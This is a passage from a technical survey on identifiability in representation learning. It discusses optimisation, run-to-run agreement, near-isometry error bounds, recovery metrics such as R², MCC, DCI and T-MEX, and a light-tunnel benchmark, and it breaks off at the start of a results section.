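Another possibility is that the optimiser is stuck. A convex loss has no poor local minima, because its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The loss in the four-shape example is not convex. If we treat the coordinates of the embeddings and unembeddings as the parameters and average models A and B with $\rho = 10$, the dragon and the horse have the same embedding and the same unembedding, so the averaged model cannot distinguish them. Its loss is 0.35, compared with 0.00009 for either A or B. An optimiser that has settled near one of these models would have to pass through much higher losses to reach the other in a straight line. There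 may be an easier route, particularly in a large network, but nothing steers gradient descent towards it when the loss is already so low.

The value at which the loss curve flattens is also weak evidence of how close training is to the optimum, because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. For InfoNCE, that minimum depends on the batch size and the true distribution of pairs.

In their simulations with discrete factors, Daunhawer and colleagues trained for 600,000 steps when content was continuous and 3 million when it was discrete, even with so few latents. The longer runs processed about 18 billion pairs, nearly 500 times as many examples as Yao and colleagues used for their image encoders. Shorter training might have worked too. But if small simulations do need this much training, a curve that looks flat after 300,000 steps on images is weak evidence that the encoder has finished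 learning.

### What optimisers and architectures favour

The constructions above show which solutions are possible at low loss, but they don't show which ones training normally produces. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them gradually, so it may favour some low-loss solutions over others. Several experiments suggest that trained networks agree with each other more than they would in the worst case.

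In 2020, Roeder and colleagues began with an 18-class simulation that met all the conditions of their theorem. A network with two-dimensional embeddings generated the labels, and two new networks of the same design learned to predict them. After about 4,000 training steps, the new networks' embeddings were linear transformations of each other, with small errors.

They then trained pairs of encoders on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each encoder had to match the top part of an image to the bottom part of the same image, among parts of other images. The linear similarity between the two encoders rose during training, and its final value was higher with more data or larger networks, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. They also compared four published versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers, the only ones the theorem covers, were much more alike than the earlier layers.

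The GPT-2 comparison kept only the directions in which each representation varied most, up to 768 of them. This avoids spurious correlations from noisy directions, but it may hide differences in weaker features.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect of network size in 2025. They trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on artificial data, using 20 random starts for each network width from 16 to 256. Wider networks had more similar representations on average, and the similarity varied less between pairs. However, the researchers excluded models with an accuracy of 90% or less, which removed more narrow networks than wide ones. The wider networks' predictions were also closer to each other in the distance based on log probabilities, so the experiment does not show that wide networks learn the same representation when their predictions still differ on unlikely labels.

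Their experiments on CIFAR-10 gave more mixed results. They trained ten classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings, in which each class formed a cluster. Cars were always next to trucks, and cats next to dogs, but aeroplanes were next to birds in only five of the ten runs. In one pair of runs, the truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. These two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

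The neighbours that never changed are evidence that training favours some arrangements of the classes. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so alike that separating them would harm performance, while others fit equally well in several places. A two-dimensional embedding probably exaggerates the problem, because ten clusters arranged roughly in a circle can each have only two neighbours. The pair shows that models can reach the same loss by making different mistakes. Their predictions were not nearly equal, since the divergence between the models was about 1.1.

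Nobody has yet fully explained why networks learn such similar representations. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy alone gives only a weak guarantee of the linear similarity that others have observed. They suggest that the early phase of training may contribute to this similarity. Theories that tolerate small errors don't necessarily explain it either. Nelson and colleagues, whose bound relies on a decoder that nearly preserves distances, define near-identifiability by comparing exact minimisers, so their tolerance $\epsilon$ doesn't cover training that stops early.

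Agreement between runs also does not prove that the optimiser favours the true factors. Encoders trained on small crops favoured background hue over shape very consistently across runs, and this moved them away from the factors they should recover under the theorem.

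## Guarantees that tolerate small violations

Approximate identifiability theorems bound the error in the representation in terms of how badly an assumption is violated, so a slightly false assumption weakens the guarantee without voiding it. These theorems cover only some assumptions, and their bounds are often too loose to use.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson and colleagues define two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Both properties concern all encoders that minimise the expected loss, and both are defined up to a chosen group $\mathcal{H}$ of harmless transformations, such as rotations or invertible linear maps.

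- **Statistical near-identifiability:** for any two minimisers $g$ and $g'$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies $\|g(x) - h(g'(x))\| \le \epsilon$ for almost every image $x$.
- **Structural near-identifiability:** for any minimiser $g$, some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies $\|h(g(x)) - u(x)\| \le \epsilon$ for almost every $x$, where $u(x)$ are the true latents.

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the exact versions. When $\mathcal{H}$ contains only rotations, two encoders that are each within $\epsilon$ of the truth are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, so structural near-identifiability implies statistical near-identifiability, but the converse is false.

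Suppose a teapot has position $p$ and hue $q$, which are independent and have variance 1. Two sensors give the readings $p + q$ and $q$. A linear autoencoder (an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input from a short representation) compresses the two readings into one number. With unlimited data, the best such number is $0.85p + 1.38q$, up to scale, and every fully trained run finds it. The runs agree perfectly, so $\epsilon$ is zero in the statistical sense. But the number mixes the two factors, with hue accounting for 72% of its variance and position for 28%. Anyone who reads it as the hue makes a typical error of about half a standard deviation, and retraining would not reveal the error because every run finds the same mixture.

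Nelson and colleagues give a similar example from ordinary statistics. If the true relation between two variables is a curve, fitting a straight line by least squares always gives the same wrong line.

### Why preserving distances rules out other solutions

Most approximate results for single, unpaired images assume that the mixing function or the decoder nearly preserves distances. A map is a local isometry if it preserves the distances between nearby points exactly. If two functions from latents to images are local isometries and produce the same images, the map between their latents is also a local isometry. Between regions of the same dimension, such a map can only rotate, reflect and shift the whole space.

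Requiring the mixing to be a local isometry excludes many of the false solutions from nonlinear ICA. Take two Gaussian latents, and rotate each point about the origin by an angle of $\pi$ times its distance from the origin. This spiral leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so it cannot be detected from the distribution of the latents. But it is not an isometry, because two points in the same direction from the origin, at distances 1 and 1.1, start 0.1 apart and end 0.34 apart. An ordinary rotation preserves all distances, so isometry cannot exclude it. Linear ICA excludes such rotations by requiring independent, non-Gaussian latents. Horan, Richardson and Weiss combined the two steps in 2021 and proved that such latents are identifiable up to order and sign when the mixing is a local isometry.

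No real renderer is an exact isometry, so the result is useful only if it still holds under small distortions. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some identifiability results fail under such distortions. One is the result that piecewise linear mixing functions with Gaussian latents are identifiable up to a linear map. Piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, so data can hardly distinguish a false solution, such as the spiral, from a piecewise linear approximation of it.

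To demonstrate this, they generated data with a piecewise linear function that approximates a rotation whose angle depends on distance from the centre. They initialised a variational autoencoder very close to the correct solution, but training moved it to a simple rotation of the observations. The theorem identifies the true latents, but the training signal favouring them was weaker than the network's bias toward simple functions.

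### Nearly isometric mixing

Near-isometry is more robust. Buchholz and Schölkopf measure the distortion of a mixing function $f$ by $\Theta(f)$, which averages over the latent space how far the derivative of $f$ and its inverse are from the nearest rotation. If $f$ stretches one direction by 1% at some point and leaves the others unchanged, its derivative there is 0.01 from a rotation.

A theorem from the mathematics of elastic materials shows that a map whose derivative is close to some rotation at every point is close to a single rotation everywhere. Neighbouring parts of a rubber block cannot turn by different angles without stretching the rubber between them. For the same reason, the nearest rotation cannot drift enough from place to place for small local distortions to add up to a large global one.

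Let $k$ be the most isometric of all mixing functions that reproduce the data distribution. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that

$$k^{-1}(f(z)) = Az + b + r(z), \qquad \|r\| \le C\,\Theta(f),$$

where $A$ is a rotation and $\|r\|$ is an average size over the latents. The constant $C$ depends on the dimension, the shape of the latent region and the density of the latents. Halving the distortion halves the bound, and with no distortion the exact result returns.

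The remaining rotation is left to ICA, but its input is now a slightly nonlinear mixture. Buchholz and Schölkopf study this case separately, with observations $x = As + \eta\,r(s)$, where $s$ are the independent latents and $\eta$ is small. They prove that the usual ICA objective still has local optima near the correct directions. At those optima, the average correlation between recovered and true latents is at least $1 - C'\eta^2$. As in exact linear ICA, there may be other local optima, so an algorithm may not find the right ones.

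They tested this with five latents, a cubic perturbation and a million samples, starting the algorithm at the correct answer. The error grew roughly as predicted for $\eta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. They report that above 0.1 the error was already of order 1. At $\eta = 0.1$ the nonlinear part accounts for only about 1% of the variance of the observations. A cubic term grows quickly for large latents, so this may be a harsh test, but the perturbation clearly has to be very small for the error to stay small.

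The procedure is also impractical. Buchholz and Schölkopf describe the search for the most isometric model as non-convex and difficult, and their theorem assumes exact knowledge of the data distribution and of the surface that the images form. With noise or finite data, a crumpled surface made by an exact local isometry can lie arbitrarily close to the true one, so the procedure would also need to penalize bending.

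### From the distortion to the error

Nelson and colleagues move the assumption from the renderer to the trained network. Suppose that the encoder $g$ produces the representation, and a decoder $k$ turns it into the network's output. Assume that the decoder is smooth, never gives two representations the same output, and changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most $1 + L$ in either direction. Assume too that the representations fill a convex region, so that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. If all fully trained runs compute the same overall function from input to output, then their representations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

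$$\epsilon = c_n\sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the diameter of the representation space (the largest distance between two representations), and $c_n$ depends only on the number of coordinates.

The proof joins two runs through the map $T = k'^{-1} \circ k$. Because the runs have equal outputs, $T$ takes each image's representation in one run to its representation in the other. It passes through two decoders, so it changes distances by a factor of at most $(1+L)^2$. Over a space of diameter $\Delta$, no distance then changes by more than $(2L + L^2)\Delta$. Such a map is called a nearisometry. *A survey of nearisometries* (Väisälä, 2001) reviews whether every nearisometry lies near a true isometry. Every nearisometry does on bounded sets in ordinary space, and the theorem that establishes this supplies the constant $c_n$.

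The square root comes from Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose three points lie on a line, with the outer two 1 apart and the third midway between them. If the middle point moves 0.05 at right angles to the line, its distance to each of the others rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025. A change of 0.0025 in the distances therefore allows a displacement of 0.05, the square root of 0.0025.

| Distortion $L$ | $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$ | Error bound for three coordinates |
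|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.014 | 0.27 diameters |
| 0.1% | 0.045 | 0.84 diameters |
| 1% | 0.14 | 2.7 diameters |
| 10% | 0.46 | 8.6 diameters |

The last column uses the value of $c_3$ that Nelson and colleagues give, about 18.8. Two representations that have the same diameter and share a point can never be more than two diameters apart. The bound for 1% distortion is larger than that, so it rules nothing out. The theorem supports the qualitative claim that less distortion allows less disagreement, but it can't be used to certify a particular network.

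Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to the inner layers of language models, but their argument has a gap. If two such models make the same predictions, their final embeddings agree only up to a linear map, which may stretch the space. Suppose the second model's final embedding doubles one coordinate of the first's, and its unembedding halves that coordinate to compensate. If the "decoder" from the inner layer to the final one leaves its input unchanged in both models, then $L = 0$ and the theorem would imply that the inner representations agree up to a rotation, but they actually differ by a stretch. The result needs an extra condition on the linear map.

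### From a rotation to single coordinates

Nelson and colleagues apply ICA after training to get from a rotated representation to individual coordinates. The procedure first whitens the representation, rescaling it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. If two runs agreed to within $\epsilon$ before this step, they agree afterwards to within $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$, up to the order and signs of the coordinates.

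The constants can again be large. With the common log-cosh objective and three independent, uniform coordinates that are already white, the formula in the proof gives a $K$ of about $460/\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the ICA objective peaks at the right rotation. This $\mu$ is well below 1 for uniform coordinates and approaches zero as the coordinates become Gaussian. The theorem also assumes that ICA converges to an optimum that is unique up to order and sign.

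To extend the result to the true factors, which is structural identifiability, the proof replaces one of the two encoders with the inverse of the true renderer. The renderer must then be nearly isometric, the latents must be independent, non-Gaussian and of equal variance, and the autoencoder must reconstruct every image perfectly.

### Experiments on agreement between runs

Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of small autoencoders on MNIST, with two latent coordinates and three-layer decoders. They controlled the distortion by varying the activation function in six steps from a ReLU to a straight line. The disagreement between the two runs in a pair fell towards zero as the measured distortion fell, and a square-root curve fitted the results. The results at the linear end are weak evidence for the new theorem, however, because a linear autoencoder finds the two directions in which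 the data vary most, so its runs should agree up to a rotation even without the theorem. The linear networks, whose runs agreed most closely, also reconstructed the digits worst.

They then compared pairs of published networks. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, Pythia is a family of language models, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. The table gives the average distance between the two representations of an input, as a fraction of the diameter, after applying the best transformation of each kind.

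| Pair of networks | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA processes each network separately, whereas finding the best rotation requires both networks' representations of the same inputs. ICA still achieved between 25% and 59% of the improvement that the best rotation gave over reordering the coordinates.

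For the masked autoencoders, a linear map removed more than half of the error that remained after the rotation. Much of the difference between runs was therefore stretching, which nearly isometric decoders would prevent. Part of this improvement may be overfitting, since a linear map has more free coefficients than a rotation and Nelson and colleagues fitted and evaluated it on the same data. An error of 0.1 diameters is also hard to judge without a baseline, such as the error from placing every input at the average representation.

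### Experiments on the true factors

To test structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image datasets with known factors and applied ICA to the learned representations. They varied only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to limit distortion. The scores below measure modularity, the degree to which each learned coordinate encodes just one true factor.

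| Method | Shapes3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

On the three rendered collections, ICA raised modularity by more than half without further training, roughly matching or exceeding the β-VAE, a method designed for disentanglement. On MPI3D, the only collection of real photographs, ICA raised modularity by 0.02, much less than the standard error of 0.12.

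Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but their main comparison leaves out models with discrete latents. Their appendix includes one, QLAE, which restricts each coordinate to a small set of values and scored higher on all four benchmarks. The factors in these benchmarks vary in steps, which suits QLAE but differs from the continuous latents in the theorem.

The experiment departs from the theorem in other ways. The autoencoders had twice as many coordinates as there were true factors, so some coordinates stayed inactive and the representations did not fill a region of full dimension. Nelson and colleagues therefore skipped the theorem's whitening step. They also used the true factors to choose the weight decay and the stopping point, but these factors would not be available for ordinary photographs.

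### Separating biology from batch effects

The most practical experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of stained cells. Biologists switch off a gene and look for changes in the cells. But the images also vary with the plate (the tray the cells grow on), the microscope and the laboratory. A classifier can rely on these batch effects instead of the biology and then fail on a new plate.

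Nelson and colleagues fitted whitening and ICA to about 222,000 image patches without using labels. They then trained classifiers to distinguish treated cells from 22,062 untreated controls and tested them on held-out plates. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a classifier ranks a random treated sample above a random control, so random guessing gives 0.5. Concentration is the relative improvement in AUROC from using the most important quarter of the coordinates instead of the rest. The AUROC values are averages over the study's six genes.

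| Representation | AUROC | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 0.163 |
| Whitened | 0.717 | 0.332 |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.733 | 0.386 |
| Whitened, then a random rotation | 0.703 | 0.287 |

ICA had the highest AUROC for every gene, though it beat whitening by only 0.004 for PLK1, which was already the easiest. The random rotation is a good control because it keeps exactly the same information as whitening. It gave worse results, so the choice of axes affects these classifiers, which split on one coordinate at a time. Whitening alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain in AUROC and three quarters of the gain in concentration.

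The result shows that ICA made the representation more useful on new plates. It is weaker evidence that ICA separated biology from batch effects, because both measures track only information about the treatment. A direct test would try to predict the plate from the coordinates that matter most for biology and, separately, from the others. The structural theorem doesn't cover this model, because it requires perfect reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that masked training can prevent perfect reconstruction, and that the network may then consistently recover something other than the true factors.

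### Are renderers and cameras nearly isometric?

Nelson and colleagues give a simple example where the assumption holds. A white square slides across a black background, and each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Position therefore maps to images without distortion, up to a constant scale. Even here, they must first blur the image, because with hard edges the pixel distance between two images grows as the square root of the shift, and the ratio of distance to shift grows without bound as the shift shrinks.

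The distortion appears when the square can also change size, because moving a larger square changes more pixels. If the largest square is $R/R_0$ times as wide as the smallest, Nelson and colleagues bound the distortion factor $1 + L$ by $\sqrt{R/R_0}$. Choosing the best overall scale reduces this bound to $(R/R_0)^{1/4}$. A square that can double in width then has a distortion of at most 19%, and keeping the bound to 1% would limit the variation in width to 4%.

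A teapot scene is less favourable. Suppose the teapot looks half as wide at the back of the scene as at the front. It then covers a quarter of the area, so the same change of hue moves the image half as far in pixel distance. No overall scale can bring the distortion factor below $\sqrt2$, a distortion of 41%. The factors also differ in visibility, since a change in the background's hue alters most of the image, while a small rotation mainly alters edges and shading. Because the structural theorem gives all latents equal variance, we can't rescale a less visible factor to compensate.

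Buchholz and Schölkopf, however, show that random smooth functions from a few latents to many outputs become nearly isometric as the number of outputs grows. With $n$ latents and $m$ outputs, the expected squared distance of the derivative from an isometry is at most $(n^2 + n)/m$. For ten latents and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is 0.0007, or a typical distance of about 0.03. But the bound assumes that outputs are drawn independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph respond similarly to a change in the latents, so the effective number of outputs is far smaller. Extra pixels also would not average out a systematic distortion like the one in the example of the teapot's hue.

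Researchers can measure the distortion of a trained decoder, as Nelson and colleagues did for MNIST, but not that of the renderer, because that would require changing the true latents by known amounts. Even a decoder that is isometric and reconstructs every image doesn't show whether the renderer distorts the true factors. In the sliding-square example, suppose the true factor is the cube of the position. The renderer then distorts that factor, but the set of possible images is the same, and a decoder that takes the position as its input is still isometric and reconstructs every image.

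### Bounds based on the training loss

The theorems above still compare exact minimisers. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) bounds the error of an encoder that stops short of the minimum. LeJEPA aligns the representations of paired views and, in place of the entropy term, pushes the distribution of the outputs towards a standard Gaussian.

Their model assumes independent Gaussian latents that all change between views at the same rate, so that each has a correlation of $\rho$ with its new value. A linear function of a latent then has the same correlation, $\rho$, between views, while its quadratic part has a correlation of $\rho^2$, its cubic part $\rho^3$, and so on. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the views agree less. If the alignment loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$, the nonlinear part of the representation has a total variance of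 at most

$$D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

If the covariance of the outputs is within $\epsilon$ of its target, the outputs' mean squared distance from a rotation of the true latents is at most $D + (\epsilon + D)^2$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and an excess loss of 0.009, $D$ is 0.05, compared with a variance of 1 for each latent. With $\rho = 0.99$ and the same excess loss, $D$ is 0.45, because distortion adds much less to the loss when the views barely differ.

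These bounds contain no large hidden constant, and they held in almost all of Klindt and colleagues' simulations. But the Gaussian assumption matters. In images of a two-jointed robot arm, a linear function of the joint angles explained 95% of the representation's variance when the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian with $\rho = 0.99$. It never explained more than 50% when a trained controller moved the arm. The controller's movements also broke the assumption of equal rates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the distribution.

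*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the approximate guarantee to other latent distributions for which linear features persist best between views. The excess loss is then divided by twice the difference between the correlation of linear features and that of the most persistent nonlinear features. The outputs must have exactly the same distribution as the latents.

### Violations that remain uncovered

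The near-isometry theorems still fail when discrete factors split the latents into disconnected regions. Suppose that the latents of hares and cows occupy two separate regions. A map could rotate the hares' region by 90 degrees and leave the cows' region alone without distorting any distance within either. This map would be a perfect local isometry, but no single rotation would describe it. Buchholz and Schölkopf state that their result does not apply to latents in disconnected regions, and Nelson and colleagues exclude such latents by requiring convexity. Neither team offers a version that treats a gap between regions as a small violation. Theorems about quantised factors guarantee less complete recovery and also require a connected region.

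These guarantees only partly cover retrieved pairs whose content differs slightly. The near-isometry theorems use single images, so they don't cover an encoder that learns from pairs. Klindt and colleagues' model lets every latent differ between views but requires all of them to be equally correlated, whereas in retrieved pairs the content hardly changes and the style may be entirely new. None of these guarantees bounds how much content an encoder keeps when the hues in a pair differ by 8% of their range.

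Some theorems split an observation into three parts and assume that these are independent given the latents. In a chest X-ray, how deeply the patient breathed in affects several regions at once, so the regions remain dependent even when the state of disease is known. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allows such dependence and uses its strength to bound the resulting error in the latents as a group, but leaves approximate recovery of single latents to future work. The bound also divides by a constant that measures how strongly a change in the latents alters the distribution of one part of the image. Estimating that constant would again require the true latents.

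## Measuring recovery where the true factors are known

Researchers know the true factors in rendered scenes and controlled experiments, so they can check directly what an encoder has recovered. But the common measures of recovery can all give misleading results, especially when the factors depend on each other.

### Predicting a factor from the representation

The most common measure is $R^2$. Researchers fit a regression that predicts a true factor $z_i$ from the representation $\hat z$, then compute the share of the factor's variance that the predictions explain. With unlimited data and the best possible regression, this share is

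$$R^2(z_i, \hat z) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[z_i \mid \hat z])}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)}.$$

A score of 1 means that the representation determines the factor. The score can fall below zero on new data if the regression predicts the factor less accurately than the factor's average would.

When the goal is block-identifiability, a high $R^2$ for every content factor is good evidence that the representation contains the content. A low $R^2$ for style suggests that it contains nothing else, but a high one doesn't prove the opposite. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, show why with a linear example. Suppose that content $c$ influences style through $s = ac + e$, where the noise $e$ is independent of $c$. For any representation computed from content alone,

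$$R^2(s, \hat z) = \frac{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c)}{a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; R^2(c, \hat z).$$

If $c$ and $e$ both have variance 1 and $a = 2$, a representation that captures content perfectly and encodes no style still predicts style with a score of 0.80. This happens to match the highest style score in von Kügelgen and colleagues' 2021 simulation.

Yao and colleagues warned of this problem in 2023, and the main results of their simulation use independent latents for that reason. If the latents are dependent, one can compare the style score with the score of a regression that predicts style from the true content. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence of encoded style.

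Daunhawer and colleagues instead remove the dependence by shuffling content at test time. Each test example then combines the style of one example with the content of another, so content no longer helps predict style, and a representation of content alone should score zero. The regression must also be fitted to shuffled examples. In the linear example, a regression fitted to the original data would predict $2c$ for the style and score −0.8 on shuffled data.

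Shuffling requires observations of the new combinations, so it works only with a simulator, a renderer or a controllable apparatus. It can also produce scenes that were rare in training, such as a hare that stands out from its surroundings, which the encoder may handle badly for reasons unrelated to content and style.

### Matching single coordinates to single factors

$R^2$ says little about whether each coordinate holds a single factor. For that, many researchers use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each of $d$ true factors with a different learned coordinate, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average absolute correlation:

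$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\mathrm{corr}(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)})|.$$

The correlation can be Pearson's or Spearman's. Spearman's compares ranks, so it allows each coordinate to be a nonlinear function of its factor, as long as the function is monotonic. The standard version of the metric needs as many coordinates as factors.

Dependence between the factors inflates this score too. Suppose two factors have variance 1 and correlation $r$, and each learned coordinate is one factor plus half of the other. The MCC is 0.89 when $r = 0$ and 0.99 when $r = 0.9$, although the coordinates mix the factors in the same proportions. Yao, Huang and colleagues write that a linear mixture of two factors would reach an MCC of 1. This is true only if the factors are perfectly correlated, but they are right that a mixture can score highly.

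DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Researchers train one predictor per factor and record how much each predictor relies on each coordinate. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of coordinate $i$'s total importance that comes from predicting factor $j$, out of $K$ factors. The disentanglement of that coordinate is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}.$$

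A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for predicting only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement score averages these values, giving more weight to coordinates with greater total importance. Completeness measures whether the prediction of each factor depends on a single coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurately the coordinates predict the factors.

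The disentanglement score depends on the number of factors. A coordinate that matters equally for two factors scores 0 if there are only two, but 0.70 if there are ten. Dependence between the factors can also lower the score of a representation that doesn't mix them. In the linear example above, if the representation is just $c$, the predictors for content and style both use this one coordinate, so its disentanglement is 0 even though it contains a single factor.

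### Testing a representation against a stated model

Yao, Huang and colleagues propose a score that accounts for dependence between factors. Researchers first state a measurement model, which is a table of the factors that each part of the representation should depend on. The table may come from an identifiability theorem or from the needs of a particular task. For each part $\hat z_j$ and each factor $z_i$, they then test the hypothesis

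$$\hat z_j \perp\!\!\!\perp z_i \mid \text{all the other true factors},$$

which says that $\hat z_j$ and $z_i$ are independent once the other factors are known. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the part counts as depending on the factor. The T-MEX score (for "test-based measurement exclusivity") is the number of entries in the table that disagree with the test results, so lower is better.

In the linear example, a representation of content alone is correlated with style, but it doesn't vary with style once content is known. A reliable test therefore finds no dependence on style given content, and the score is 0.

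Because statistical tests make errors, even a perfect representation may score above 0. If the tests wrongly reject with probability at most $\alpha$ and detect real dependence with probability at least $\beta$, the expected score of a representation that fits the model is at most

$$\alpha \times (\text{entries stating no dependence}) + (1-\beta) \times (\text{entries stating dependence}).$$

For one representation that should depend on only the first of three factors, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, this is 0.10.

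Yao, Huang and colleagues tested the score in a simulation with this measurement model. An invertible network mixed three hidden factors, and an encoder was supposed to recover only $z_1$. They compared a well-trained encoder, an undertrained one, and the well-trained encoder's output after they had mixed in $z_2$ and $z_3$.

| Representation | T-MEX | $R^2$ for $z_1$ | $R^2$ for $z_2$ | $R^2$ for $z_3$ |
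|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The mixed representation has lower $R^2$ scores for $z_2$ and $z_3$ than the well-trained one. Someone relying on those scores would wrongly conclude that the mixed representation excludes these unwanted factors better, when only it contains them. T-MEX ranks the two correctly. It also tracked the error in a causal estimate that used the representation in place of $z_1$ to adjust for confounding, but with only three representations, the evidence for this relationship is limited.

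A second test used videos of groups of three ants, some of which researchers had exposed to a pathogen. The goal was to estimate how exposure affects grooming. Yao, Huang and colleagues scored 2,400 models that detect grooming and kept those with an accuracy above 80%. Models with a T-MEX score of 1 had larger errors in the estimated effect than models with a score of 0 (p = 0.0047). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure its size.

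T-MEX tests whether a representation excludes the wrong factors but barely tests whether the representation keeps the right one. If $z_1$ is symmetric around zero, the representation $|z_1|$ loses the sign of $z_1$ and would still score 0. A constant, which contains no information, would score about 1, better than the deliberately mixed representation. The $R^2$ for $z_1$ would be zero in both cases, so it makes sense to report the two measures together.

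The score also counts dependences without measuring their size. With enough data, a test will detect a dependence on style too weak to matter, but with too little it may miss a substantial one, which makes the representation look better than it is.

### Two identifiable methods with different results

In 2023, Yao and colleagues compared their multi-view method with Ada-GVAE, a variational autoencoder that also learns from pairs of images. A random subset of the factors differed between the two images in each pair. The images came from 3DIdent and MPI3D complex, a version of the robot-arm dataset with more complicated objects. The table shows the DCI disentanglement scores.

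| Method | MPI3D complex | 3DIdent |
|---|---|---|
| Ada-GVAE | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Multi-view method | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Yao and colleagues note that both methods are identifiable in theory. Both should score close to 1 if every assumption held and training reached the optimum. On 3DIdent, which has ten factors, a method would score 0.30 if every coordinate mattered equally for five factors, and 0.09 if every coordinate mattered equally for about eight. MPI3D has seven factors, so 0.42 corresponds to about three and 0.11 to between five and six. Even the better method is therefore far from isolating single factors.

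The low scores on 3DIdent can't be due to stepwise factors like those in MPI3D, because 3DIdent's factors are continuous and independent. Its teapot images don't prevent recovery either, since Zimmermann and colleagues' encoder recovered single factors from them almost perfectly.

Yao and colleagues suggest that their method did better because it does not have to reconstruct the image, which is hard when images are complex. They note that contrastive methods have also overtaken autoencoders in classification and object discovery. But neither task measures how well a method recovers the factors, and the two methods differ in more than reconstruction. Adding a decoder and a reconstruction loss to the multi-view method would test their explanation more directly.

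### An optical experiment with known inputs

Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to recover latent factors that may influence one another, and often the causal graph that connects them. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested CRL methods on photographs from a physical apparatus, because a real camera adds noise while a renderer follows its formula exactly.

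The apparatus is a "light tunnel", a long chamber with a light source at one end and a camera at the other. The light source has red, green and blue LEDs, each with 256 brightness levels. On its way to the camera, the light passes through two rotatable polarisers, which are filters that transmit only light vibrating in one direction. Sensors measure the polarisers' angles, the light source's current, and the infrared and visible light at three points along the tunnel.

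A computer sets the three brightness levels, $R$, $G$ and $B$, and the two polariser angles, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. These five inputs are the true factors. The researchers know their values exactly and can draw them from any distribution.

The images depend on the inputs in a simple way. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the LED settings, except in the middle of the image, where the camera is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to

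$$\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + \beta_0,$$

where $\beta_0$ is a small amount of light that gets through even when the polarisers are at right angles. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so it stays the same if both polarisers turn together. The individual angles show up only in a halo of light reflected off the polarisers' frames.

Despite this, the photographs contain enough information to recover all five inputs. Gamella and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 photographs labelled with the correct inputs, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.976 on new photographs.

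The inputs came from causal models that satisfied each method's assumptions about them, so the experiment tests only assumptions about the mixing function. The tunnel violates some of these. Many theorems assume that the latents determine the observation exactly, but here the same inputs produce slightly different photographs each time, because the light source flickers at 2,000 cycles per second and the sensors add noise. The polarisers change the strength of this noise, so even a theory that allows for noise simply added to the image would not cover it.

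To measure the effect of these violations, Gamella and colleagues built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. It uses physical formulas for the sensor readings and a small neural network for the images. If a method succeeds on the simulator's data but fails on the real data, something about the real mixing process is probably responsible.

### How three methods performed

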